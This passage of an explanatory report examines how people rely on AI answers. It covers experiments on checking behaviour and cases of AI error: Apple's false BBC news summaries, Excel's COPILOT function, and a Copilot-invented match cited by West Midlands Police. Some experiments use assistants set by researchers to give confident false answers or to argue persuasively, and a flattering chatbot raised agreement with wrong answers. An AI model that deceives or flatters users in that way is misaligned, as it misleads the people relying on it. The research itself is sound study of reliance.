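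*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 917 people answered questions about short videos, such as which floor of the Louvre thieves robbed in 2025. Some people had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed them. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds of three questions each, then followed the researchers' instructions to give false, specific and confident answers in the third.

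Compared with having no AI, the false answers cut accuracy by 29 to 32 percentage points among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, and by 5 to 9 points among those who had. Only about 20% of the answers from people who had not watched it were correct. Checking would have taken little time for the half of participants whose videos were less than a minute long, but in the false round, about 40% of answers about these shorter videos came from people who had asked the AI and not opened the video.

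People chose whether to watch, and many more skipped the relevant part when they had an AI to ask. Those who skipped it with an AI may therefore have differed from those who skipped it without one, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy with or without AI. It stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a helpful assistant, a false one or none. This doesn't show that the AI made people falsely sure of themselves, because people without AI who hadn't watched the relevant part were nearly as confident as those who had, even though they got only about half of the questions on longer videos right.

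### Getting people to ask again

The AI search tool in the car experiment did not mark doubtful numbers. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colour highlights would help. They gave 120 people an AI search tool and three pairs of cars, again with an error likely on the last pair. One group saw plain text, another saw measurements highlighted in green or red, and a third saw only the red highlights.

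The colours came from the model's probabilities. A language model generates text in short pieces called *tokens*, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The tool coloured a measurement green if its token had a probability above 50%, and red otherwise. For 47.2 cubic feet, it used the probability of "47" and ignored the decimal. The researchers had to use the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not make these probabilities available for GPT-3.5.

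A token's probability measures how likely the model is to produce that piece of text, and it can be high even when the claim is false. If a model had learned a wrong measurement from many web pages, it could give that number a high probability, and the tool would colour it green.

On the last choice, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who saw colours and began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second choice, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, when it was often wrong. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either choice. The three groups' ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly, so the colours made people check more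 without clearly lowering their trust in the tool as a whole.

The test favoured the colour highlighting, however. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair of cars. Mistakes therefore tended to appear in red, and anyone who asked again would usually get the right number. Even so, more than four in ten people with highlighting chose the wrong car. In ordinary use, some mistakes would be green, and asking the same model again might produce the same mistake.

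### When a search engine is one click away

Searchers can usually turn to other sources, and Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants do so in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each beside a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that had already posted its answer. The chatbot was wrong on half of them. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's wrong version named Asian elephants. Participants could click a button to open Google's ordinary results or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

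Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no measurable difference to whether they checked. People were more likely to open a website when they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, but they were poor judges of which questions were too hard. Those doubts led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, and were associated with slightly lower accuracy overall.

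Participants also rated their agreement with statements such as "I can trust AI chatbots." Those whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 31% lower odds of choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and about 72% higher odds when it was right. Over all six questions, the two effects cancelled out. But a chatbot that is wrong half the time is unusually inaccurate, and the same level of trust in a more accurate one would help more often than it hurt.

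Yazan and colleagues interpret these ratings as the trust people had before the task, but they collected them afterward. Noticing the chatbot's mistakes could have lowered people's trust, rather than low trust helping them notice mistakes. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some of the most trusting.

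People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be because the researchers picked topics on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone who checked could easily find a page that agreed with it. People who made more use of other AI tools got more answers right. But they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so people who consult several AIs may have been more accurate anyway.

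Only about 1% of the ordinary pages people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to, even though they had working links. Li and Aral found that links raise trust in an answer even when one of them is bad.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral (p = 0.030). The warm version, given to half of them, used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so warmth probably made people more lenient towards all the chatbot's answers. Presentation can therefore change reliance without giving people any information about accuracy, though a friendly tone is not the same as a familiar product.

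In the video experiment, errors did prompt some extra checking. In the last round, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video for 8% of questions about shorter videos with the helpful assistant, and for 16% with the false assistant. The increase was smaller for longer videos, from 10% to 14%. Some false answers may have looked implausible, and checking one video is easier than settling a disagreement between websites.

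### Whether experience corrects overtrust

People came to rely more on a helpful assistant as they used it. In the video experiment, the share of answers from the AI alone rose from 22% in the first round to 42% in the third for shorter videos, and from 37% to 59% for longer ones. This was reasonable while the assistant was accurate, but it would have left people more exposed if it had started giving false answers. Møller and colleagues attribute the harm in the false round partly to trust built up in the two good rounds. They had no group whose assistant gave false answers from the start, so they can't show how much the good rounds contributed.

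Jones and colleagues tested directly whether people learn from an assistant's record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant instructed to argue for particular answers. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

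In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The always-right assistant's success rose from 80% to 95%. What participants learned didn't fully carry over to the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about. The always-wrong assistant persuaded 61% of them on that question, although they had just seen it get four answers in a row wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% of such unsure people would have switched by chance. Participants rated this assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many relied on it without trusting it.

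The second experiment was the same except that participants never saw the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 89% of them and the always-right one persuaded 90%. Participants did rate the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, and on questions where they began with high confidence, they resisted false arguments more than true ones. But their reliance on the assistant did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

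A third experiment, the source of the figures in the first section, confirmed the pattern by randomly assigning whether people saw the correct answers. In a related result, *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learned through repeated experience to correct for an AI's confidence signals. They too received immediate feedback, and the paper predicts that learning will be harder when feedback is late or missing.

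In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, before either adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 50%. When people already rely this much on an AI outside a well-known product, placing it inside one can't increase their reliance much.

These assistants were designed to persuade, and participants had no money at stake. An AI Overview doesn't offer further arguments when a reader doubts it, so the persuasion rates probably don't apply to search. The effect of feedback is more likely to apply, because it also appeared when the assistant gave a one-line hint with no argument.

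Jones and colleagues argue, but did not measure, that everyday users seldom get feedback this good. People usually ask an AI about things they don't know, the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a job application can fail for many reasons. Some tasks do give quick feedback, as when someone follows wrong directions.

Even with perfect feedback, people would be slow to learn that an AI makes mistakes if its errors are uncommon. People could spot the always-wrong assistant at once, but AI Overviews were wrong 9% of the time in Oumi's test. At that rate, someone who found out whether each of five answers was right would have a 62% chance of seeing no errors (0.91⁵). After 20 answers, the chance would still be 15%. If people find out whether an answer was right only once in every ten searches, learning this about 20 answers would take 200 searches.

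In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open an outside website. If searchers behave the same way, those who trust AI answers most will discover the fewest mistakes and have the least reason to change their minds. The experiments were too short to test this, since each participant answered only a handful of questions in a single session.

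## Apple's AI summaries of news notifications

In December 2024, some iPhone owners in Britain received a false AI-written statement under the name of BBC News. Unlike the people in the experiments on wrong answers, they had not asked an AI anything. Apple had launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the UK that week. One feature rewrote several waiting notifications from the same app as a single short alert.

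### True stories, false headlines

Apple's alert summarized three BBC stories in one line, which began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the murder of the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

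The BBC later published the false alert beside one of its own, which called Mangione a "CEO shooting suspect" and described an angry outburst outside court. If Apple's model was summarizing that alert or a similar one, it apparently turned the shooting in the case into a claim that Mangione had shot himself.

Other summaries also kept the subject of a story but changed what had happened. On 21 November, a summary of New York Times alerts included "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A ProPublica journalist drew attention to a screenshot of the summary, but the BBC could not verify it. On 3 January 2025, a summary of BBC News alerts announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explains that he had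 only won his semi-final and that the final was that evening. A summary of BBC Sport alerts that day correctly reported that Littler had yet to play the final, but it also described Rafael Nadal, who is Spanish, as a Brazilian tennis player who had come out as gay. The original story seems to have been about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

Apple first responded publicly on 6 January. In a statement quoted in BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, Apple did not dispute the errors. It said the features were still in beta testing and promised an update to make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, objected that a clearer label would only pass the job of checking to users. Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps later that month, after a faulty summary of a Washington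 Post story, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

### Whose claim it seemed to be

According to the technology site 9to5Mac, the summary sat on top of the app's stack of notifications, and tapping it revealed the original texts. This made it easier to check than an AI Overview. But the summary was meant to save people from reading each alert, so someone who saw no reason to doubt it had little reason to tap. A false headline is also hard to spot from its content, because news organisations send alerts about surprising events.

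Only a small icon, an arrow with a few lines, distinguished a summary from an ordinary alert. The technology blog Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* (2025) argues that most users didn't know to look for the icon, even if they had knowingly turned on a beta feature, and so could reasonably conclude that BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. This is one writer's judgment rather than a measurement, but the false headline did appear next to the BBC's logo.

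A reader might have thought the claim came from the BBC or from Apple, or recognised it as machine-written text that neither had checked. A reader who thought it came from the BBC was trusting the BBC, like the searcher who thinks "Google says so".

Readers trusted the iPhone in a different way. Before Apple added the summaries, the lock screen showed the words an app had sent, and readers could rely on it to deliver them faithfully without having any opinion of Apple as a news source. The summaries appeared in the same place, but Apple's AI had written them. A survey that asked iPhone owners how far they trusted Apple on current affairs would not measure their trust in the lock screen.

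The screenshots show that false claims appeared under the BBC's name on a screen Apple controlled, but not how many people believed those claims. At the time, Apple had not disclosed how many reports of faulty summaries it had received. Each summary depended on which alerts were waiting on a particular phone, so most were probably unique. Readers who believed a false summary had no reason to post a screenshot of it, so the known cases come from people who noticed something wrong, including the ProPublica journalist and the Washington Post's own technology columnist.

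Daring Fireball's author found the summaries very useful and their mistake rate very low. Even a very low rate can produce a steady supply of embarrassing errors across many users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one summarised headline in 1,000 is false and each user sees ten a day. Each user would see a false one about every 100 days, too rarely to learn much from, while a million users would together receive 10,000 false ones a day.

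### Italics, labels and a red warning

Apple first changed the display of its summaries when it suspended news summaries in test versions of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* describes a new notice and a new control on the lock screen. Apple changed the display again in July 2025, when it brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* describes the new appearance, and AppleInsider reports that news and entertainment was the only category with a warning at set-up.

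| Stage | What users see | When they see it |
|---|---|---|
| UK launch, December 2024 | A small icon | On every summary |
| iOS 18.3 tests, January 2025 | Italic text, for apps other than news and entertainment | On every summary |
| | A notice that the feature is in beta and may give unexpected results | When first turning summaries on |
| iOS 26 tests, July 2025 | For news, italic text and the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" | On every summary |
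| | A warning in red that summaries may change a headline's meaning | When choosing whether to include news |
| | A question asking whether to continue summarising an app's news | Once, with a summary |

The public release of iOS 26 also included news summaries, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

Neither Apple's statements to the BBC nor 9to5Mac's account of the redesign mentions testing these changes on readers. GOV.UK's warnings worked better inside the chat than before it began. This suggests that the red warning is poorly placed, because people see it when choosing their settings and may read a false headline months later. The italics appear when people read the summary, but readers have to know what they mean, as they did with the icon.

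The permanent line is the most promising change because it names the author in words, which should make readers less likely to think that the BBC wrote the sentence. They may still think that the BBC reported what the sentence says, since a summary is supposed to preserve the meaning of the original. Like Google's warning under its AI answers, the line doesn't show readers which output to check. The red warning says to "verify information", but a reader who always did so would have to open every stack, and the summaries would save no time.

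The simplest test would show people the same false summary marked with the icon, italics or the written line. Researchers would then ask who had reported the event, whether it had happened, and who had written the words. People could easily name one source for the report and another for the wording.

### The feature since its return

Better labels don't make the summaries more accurate. 9to5Mac reports that Apple had also been improving the underlying models, but heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described odd and confusing news summaries soon after the feature returned to testing.

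AI Forensics, a non-profit group that investigates algorithms, examined the model that runs on Apple's devices and reported the results in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). When given 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association in 15% of them, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. In another test, using 200 generated news stories, the summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian.

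The bias in the second result would appear only in a comparison of many summaries, because each one might be accurate on its own. The group accessed the model through Apple's tools for app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The group's figures are therefore evidence about the model, not about the error rate in the news alerts that people receive.

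Apple still offered notification summaries in iOS 27 in October 2026. In its *iPhone User Guide*, Apple credits Apple Intelligence with a "deep understanding of language" and explains how to choose which notifications to summarise. The instructions there include no warning about accuracy, though the phone may show one at set-up.

### How often AI assistants misreport the news

The BBC was studying AI chatbots during the same period, and in February 2025 it reported that 51% of the answers it had collected to questions about the news had significant issues. It also found that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article.

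A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), followed with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 shared questions. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45%, a significant sourcing issue in 31% and a significant accuracy issue in 20%. An answer could count towards the 45% because it gave no sources or too little context, even if nothing in it was false.

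| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would have been considerably lower, at about 34%. The share also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

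One answer closely resembles the Apple case because it attached a real organisation's name to something that organisation had not reported as fact. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as reporting. The reader at least had a link to follow, but it led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information.

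The evaluators worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, so they had both expertise and a stake in the result. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use their material where possible, which may have produced more strained attributions than ordinary questions would. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. The models have changed again since then, so these figures are not current error rates. The journalists also did not study phone alerts, where the model condenses a few headlines and does not have to find web pages.

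### Who gets the blame

The BBC also commissioned audience research. According to the EBU report, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. Some 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors. This fits Stewart's finding that the more reputable party can lose trust through a link with a less reputable one.

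People blame AI companies as well as news organisations for errors in AI-generated news, but the share who blame news organisations depends on how researchers ask. In BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, 35% of UK adults instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for such errors, while 23% said that news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name even when the AI's summarising caused the error.

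The survey asked about an imagined mistake, and people may react differently to a real one. Measuring the damage to the BBC would require comparing trust in it among people who had seen a false summary and similar people who had not. If the survey answers are right, though, one false summary can lead a reader to believe a headline because it seems to come from the BBC and then, after discovering the mistake, to doubt the BBC's accurate reporting.

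Publishers could not exclude their apps from the feature when the complaints began. Daring Fireball defends leaving the choice to users, because notifications belong to the people who receive them. It compares the feature to an email filter that the sender can't refuse. Unlike a filter, which only sorts messages, the feature rewrites them under the sender's name.

A false summary can also harm the publisher more than the reader. Believing a false darts result for a few hours does most readers almost no harm, so by the arithmetic in the first section they may be right not to take even a few seconds to check it. The BBC could lose some of its reputation over the same alert, but it can't check the summary first because the phone generates it after the BBC has sent the news.

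## Microsoft Copilot in Excel and everyday office work

When AI puts a wrong answer in a spreadsheet, other cells can count or multiply it, and the result looks as exact as any other total. A false headline on a phone usually goes no further than the person who reads it. Microsoft built two ways to put AI output into Excel cells: the COPILOT function, which it has since withdrawn, and the Copilot side pane.

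The function never got beyond preview testing, but it is worth studying because it put a language model where a formula normally goes. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) reports that Google was still testing a similar function in Sheets and that a third-party add-in offers one for Excel.

### A language model inside a cell

An ordinary formula such as =COUNTIF(C2:C1001,"Negative") counts the cells that contain the word "Negative", and a user can check the count by hand. The COPILOT function sent the user's instruction and the contents of any cells it referenced to a language model on Microsoft's servers, then put the reply in the grid. In April 2026 the model was GPT-4.1 mini, and Microsoft warned that the function, unlike COUNTIF, might return a different result whenever Excel recalculated.

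Microsoft recommended the COPILOT function for classifying text, among other uses. A user with customer comments in column B could fill a whole column with labels by typing one formula, =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100). Excel allowed only 100 of these calls every ten minutes, so users with long lists had good reason to send many comments in each call.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 comments, of which 200 are negative and 800 are positive. The model labels 180 of the negative comments correctly but misses 20, including "Lovely, another parcel left out in the rain". It also labels 40 of the positive comments negative, so 94% of its labels are right. The COUNTIF formula correctly counts 220 negative labels, so someone who inspects the formula will find nothing wrong.

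If the shop sends a £12.50 voucher for each negative comment, the next cell shows £2,750.00 instead of the correct £2,500.00. The total is only 10% too high because some of the errors cancel out, but 40 vouchers go to happy customers and 20 unhappy customers get none.

Now suppose that Microsoft updates the model and Excel classifies the same comments again.

| | Before the update | After the update |
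|---|---|---|
| Negative comments labelled negative | 180 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Positive comments labelled negative | 40 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Labels that are right | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Total from COUNTIF | 220 | 176 |

The manager sees complaints fall by 20%, although no customer has changed their mind and the labels have become slightly more accurate. A model's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether its totals are right. The totals depend on how many errors the model makes in each direction, and an update can change that balance.

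The manager could catch this by comparing some of the comments with their labels. With 6% of the labels wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors 29% of the time (0.94²⁰), and a sample of 50 about 5% of the time. But someone who has used Excel for years is probably more accustomed to checking formulas than to checking whether text labels are correct.

### Where Microsoft put the warnings

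Microsoft advised users to do calculations with native formulas, and not to use the function to look up data in a workbook or for tasks with legal, regulatory or compliance implications. It recommended the function for work in which "deterministic accuracy is not required". That division is hard to keep to. In the voucher example, labelling comments with the function and counting the labels with COUNTIF both follow Microsoft's advice, but the resulting count is wrong.

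According to Office Watch, every call to the function showed users the warning "AI-generated content may be incorrect", whether the answer was right or wrong. The list of unsuitable tasks was on a support page that users had to find themselves. Office Watch notes that Excel displays a specific disclaimer whenever someone uses its stock or currency data, and argues that Microsoft could have done the same for this function.

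Microsoft advised users who wanted to keep their results from changing to copy them and paste them back as plain values. This stops the recalculation, but it also removes the formula, the only sign in the cell that AI wrote the label. Office Watch gave its readers the same advice when Microsoft announced the function's retirement, so that their workbooks wouldn't break. Where people followed this advice, the AI's labels now look as if a person typed them. A colleague who opens the file can't see that AI wrote them, so can't take that into account when deciding how far to trust them.

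The published tests of Excel's COPILOT function were informal. Office Watch's *Excel’s COPILOT() Function Gets Facts Wrong* describes errors "from subtle omissions to outright fabrications" and failures to sort lists properly. In *Introducing Excel's new COPILOT function*, the accountants' body ICAEW tried a prompt about a different region, called the function a little "buggy", and joked that there might be some debate about how many states there were.

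*Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands*, from Office Watch, describes a test of the formula =COPILOT("sum the numbers above"). It returned 15, which was wrong, and Office Watch could not work out where the 15 had come from. The model probably never received the numbers, because the function passed along only the prompt and any cells the user referred to, and this formula referred to none. A user who can see the numbers above the cell would naturally assume that an Excel function can read them too. That mistake comes directly from experience with Excel, although Office Watch considered this a "deeply stupid" way to use the function.

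These tests don't give an error rate, and they are weak evidence about Copilot in Excel today. GPT-4.1 mini was already an old, cheap model when Microsoft retired the function. According to Microsoft, by February 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant in Word, Excel and the other Office programs, was using models from the GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

### The side pane that remains

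Office Watch objected that the side pane was no substitute for the function, because users must look over each chat reply and copy it into the sheet themselves. That would be an advantage for checking, but according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, the pane opens in a mode in which Copilot edits the workbook directly. Users can switch to a mode that proposes a plan first, or to one that keeps the answers in the chat. Microsoft made the pane the main way into Copilot in Excel and left it on by default for people with a licence, according to *MC1282571* (2026), a notice to administrators.

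Editing this way solves one of the function's problems. Copilot can write an ordinary SUM formula or build an ordinary chart, and a SUM gives the same answer every time if the data hasn't changed. But Copilot can still choose the wrong formula or cells. If it adds up rows 2 to 99 of a list that ends at row 100, Excel will consistently return the wrong total.

Microsoft's descriptions of the pane are harder to reconcile. In its guide to editing with Copilot, Microsoft tells users that they are "in control of everything that's modified", and in its comparison of the modes, it recommends the editing mode to people who want Copilot to "plan, run, and verify results". But in *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Excel*, it warns that Copilot "can't understand meaning or evaluate accuracy" and that it is critical for users to verify anything Copilot creates. Copilot could run some useful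 checks, such as confirming that a total matches its rows, but a user who reads only the recommendation may think that Copilot has already verified the results.

Microsoft has also published a document on how Copilot works and how it tests it. There Microsoft explains that two people may disagree about how useful the same output is, so it defines performance "more flexibly" than accuracy, broadly as whether the application "performs as users expect". That is reasonable for a draft email. For a spreadsheet it is an odd standard, because users' expectations may be the very thing that is wrong. The manager with the vouchers expected a number and got one. (Microsoft adds that it also tests accuracy and whether answers match their source material, using language models as judges for some of these measures.)

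In November 2026 Microsoft added links from Copilot's reply to the sheets, tables and cells it had changed. Microsoft (2026) says the links are meant to let people review the edits and help "build confidence in the changes". They should make it easier to notice a change in the wrong place. They will help less with a false label in the right place, because a user who follows a link to a cell marked "Positive" still has to read the comment to check the label. If people become more confident without catching more errors, the links will have made their calibration worse.

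### What the terms of use add

Few people read the terms of use before using Copilot in Excel, but the terms show what Microsoft is prepared to promise. In April 2026, Microsoft still described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" in its consumer terms, in effect since October 2025, and told people not to rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). After people noticed the wording, Microsoft confirmed in ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* that it needed updating.

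It would be unfair to quote that line as Microsoft's view of Copilot in Excel at work, because the terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot unless otherwise stated in a particular app. They do cover conversations with Copilot "through other Microsoft apps and websites", so users would have to work out which Copilot they had open to know whether it was for entertainment. Microsoft has since tried to make this clearer by specifying which versions of Copilot are covered by its consumer services agreement of 30 September 2026, according to its summary of changes (Microsoft, 2026).

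Microsoft's separate terms for businesses warned in August 2026 that its online services were not designed for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone or cause physical or environmental damage, and that customers who used them that way did so at their own risk. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* also forbids using its AI services to make certain consequential decisions about people without appropriate human oversight. Microsoft has kept adjusting the business terms, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a clarification, dated 15 November, about AI output.

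The shared name makes all this harder to follow. In *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* (2026), Windows Central complains that Microsoft attached "Copilot" to dozens of apps until the term was almost meaningless. To judge each component by its own performance, users must first be able to tell the components apart.

### Whether office workers check

All of these documents leave the checking to the user. The best-known evidence on whether users do it is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft. Participants described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI for work, and reported whether they had thought critically about it and how much effort that took. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's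 ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own.

The second result fits Lee and See's observation that people may rely on a machine because they have even less confidence in themselves than in the machine. A manager who is good at spotting sarcasm can check the labels and has reason to think checking is worthwhile, while the people who most need to check may be the least able to.

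The survey doesn't show that the confident workers were wrong to think less about their tasks, because the researchers didn't test whether the AI's output was right. If the workers trusted the AI with easy tasks that it did well, thinking less was a sensible use of their time. The data are also correlations between self-reports, and someone who gave a task little thought might afterwards remember the AI as having been good at it. Because the survey covered generative AI tools in general, it can't separate confidence in Copilot from confidence in the program around it.

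A field study in office software would have to record what people did. Copilot's new links could be a starting point, because each click records that someone went to look at a change. Researchers could ask volunteers to work on practice workbooks in which Copilot had made some wrong edits, then compare how often they opened and changed the wrong edits with how often they opened and changed the right ones. To test for a host effect, half the volunteers would do the same work in an unfamiliar spreadsheet program. Clicks alone would not be enough, for the same reason as with AI Overviews.

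### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, and Maccabi's supporters were banned from attending. West Midlands Police had supported the ban in a report to the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which considers the safety of large public events. Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* explains that the report referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never happened.

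The Home Secretary had already ordered an inspection of how police forces advise these groups. In late November she asked the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, to look quickly at the evidence behind this assessment (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

The force's explanation of the West Ham match changed over the following weeks. Chief Constable Craig Guildford first told MPs on the Home Affairs Committee that the claim was "completely wrong" and that he had been told it came from "some social media scraping". He added that it was one element in a document of eight or nine pages and that the force stood by the document's main points, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. He and Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara also attributed the claim to a Google search, and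 Guildford told the MPs that the force had not used AI.

In January 2026 Guildford wrote to the committee to correct this. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, which officers had used while gathering evidence about Maccabi's earlier European fixtures. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* says that the force then included the match in its report without further checks. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* notes that this was the first time Guildford had acknowledged that AI played any part in the intelligence.

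Copilot's influence on the case for the ban went beyond the invented West Ham match. In February the committee reported that some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in 2024, had also started with a query to Copilot. By then the affair had forced Guildford out, according to *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026). The committee's report, quoted by This is The Coast, found that senior officers had repeated the inaccurate information to the Safety Advisory Group and to the MPs, "suggesting that proper due diligence was not applied". The force had overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters and understated the threat to them.

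The evidence doesn't establish that the police believed Copilot because it came from Microsoft or because it was part of software they used every day. Microsoft uses the name for a website and standalone apps as well as for the assistant in Office, so the police may not have been using an embedded feature. The officers might have believed the same sentence from ChatGPT. They might also have been in a hurry, or less inclined to question a fact that supported the case they were making.

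The mistaken reference to a Google search is more suggestive. If the officers who ran the query thought of Copilot as a kind of search engine, as the university participants in Seymour and colleagues' study did, they may have expected its answer to come from a real page. But the wrong explanation could equally have arisen later, as the question passed up the ranks. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, has been investigating officers, staff and the former chief constable, and wrote to MPs about it in August 2026 (IOPC, *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct*, 2026).

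Trust in Microsoft would in any case have been a poor reason to skip this check. Football clubs publish their results, so looking up the fixture might take one minute. If correcting a false match takes the force only 40 hours of work, a very low estimate, then by the arithmetic in the first section the check is worth making whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 2,400. Few sources are reliable enough to fall below that threshold.

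Unlike the officers who used Copilot, the members of the Safety Advisory Group read about the match in a police report. Like the pasted labels in a spreadsheet, the claim had lost the only sign of where it came from, and the force did not publicly attribute it to AI until more than two months after the game. If the members trusted the claim, it was presumably because they trusted the police.

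## AI in legal databases and patient-record systems

Lawyers and doctors should be harder to mislead than shoppers or people using search engines, because they know their subject, are trained to check, and are professionally responsible for what they sign. Software that both professions have used for years now includes generative AI, so the errors that lawyers and doctors miss give some idea of how much expertise protects people.

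### A database lawyers already trusted

American lawyers have long looked up cases in two databases, LexisNexis's Lexis and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Business Law Today (2024) calls the two companies the "gold standard" of legal research. In late 2023 both introduced AI tools that answer legal questions in prose and link to cases. Thomson Reuters told customers that its tool avoided invented answers by "relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

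At least one customer reasoned the same way. In *Two years of unprecedented progress*, a post for Thomson Reuters, Ramanathan (2024) quotes a lawyer who argued that because the company "has the best case law database, lawyers can feel confident" in the AI's answers. The lawyer is describing trust transfer, although a company chooses which testimonials to print.

A month later, Westlaw's head of product management, Dahn (2024), described almost the opposite attitude in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* Dahn wrote that lawyers consulted before the launch said they would never trust an answer they knew to be AI-generated and would check it against the cases. Thomson Reuters therefore put "AI" in the tool's name to encourage checking. But the lawyers were only predicting their own behavior, and in Li and Aral's experiment an AI label barely changed people's trust.

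### The Stanford test

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the companies' claims with 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly before the main test. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 on law that varies by place or time, 30 on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

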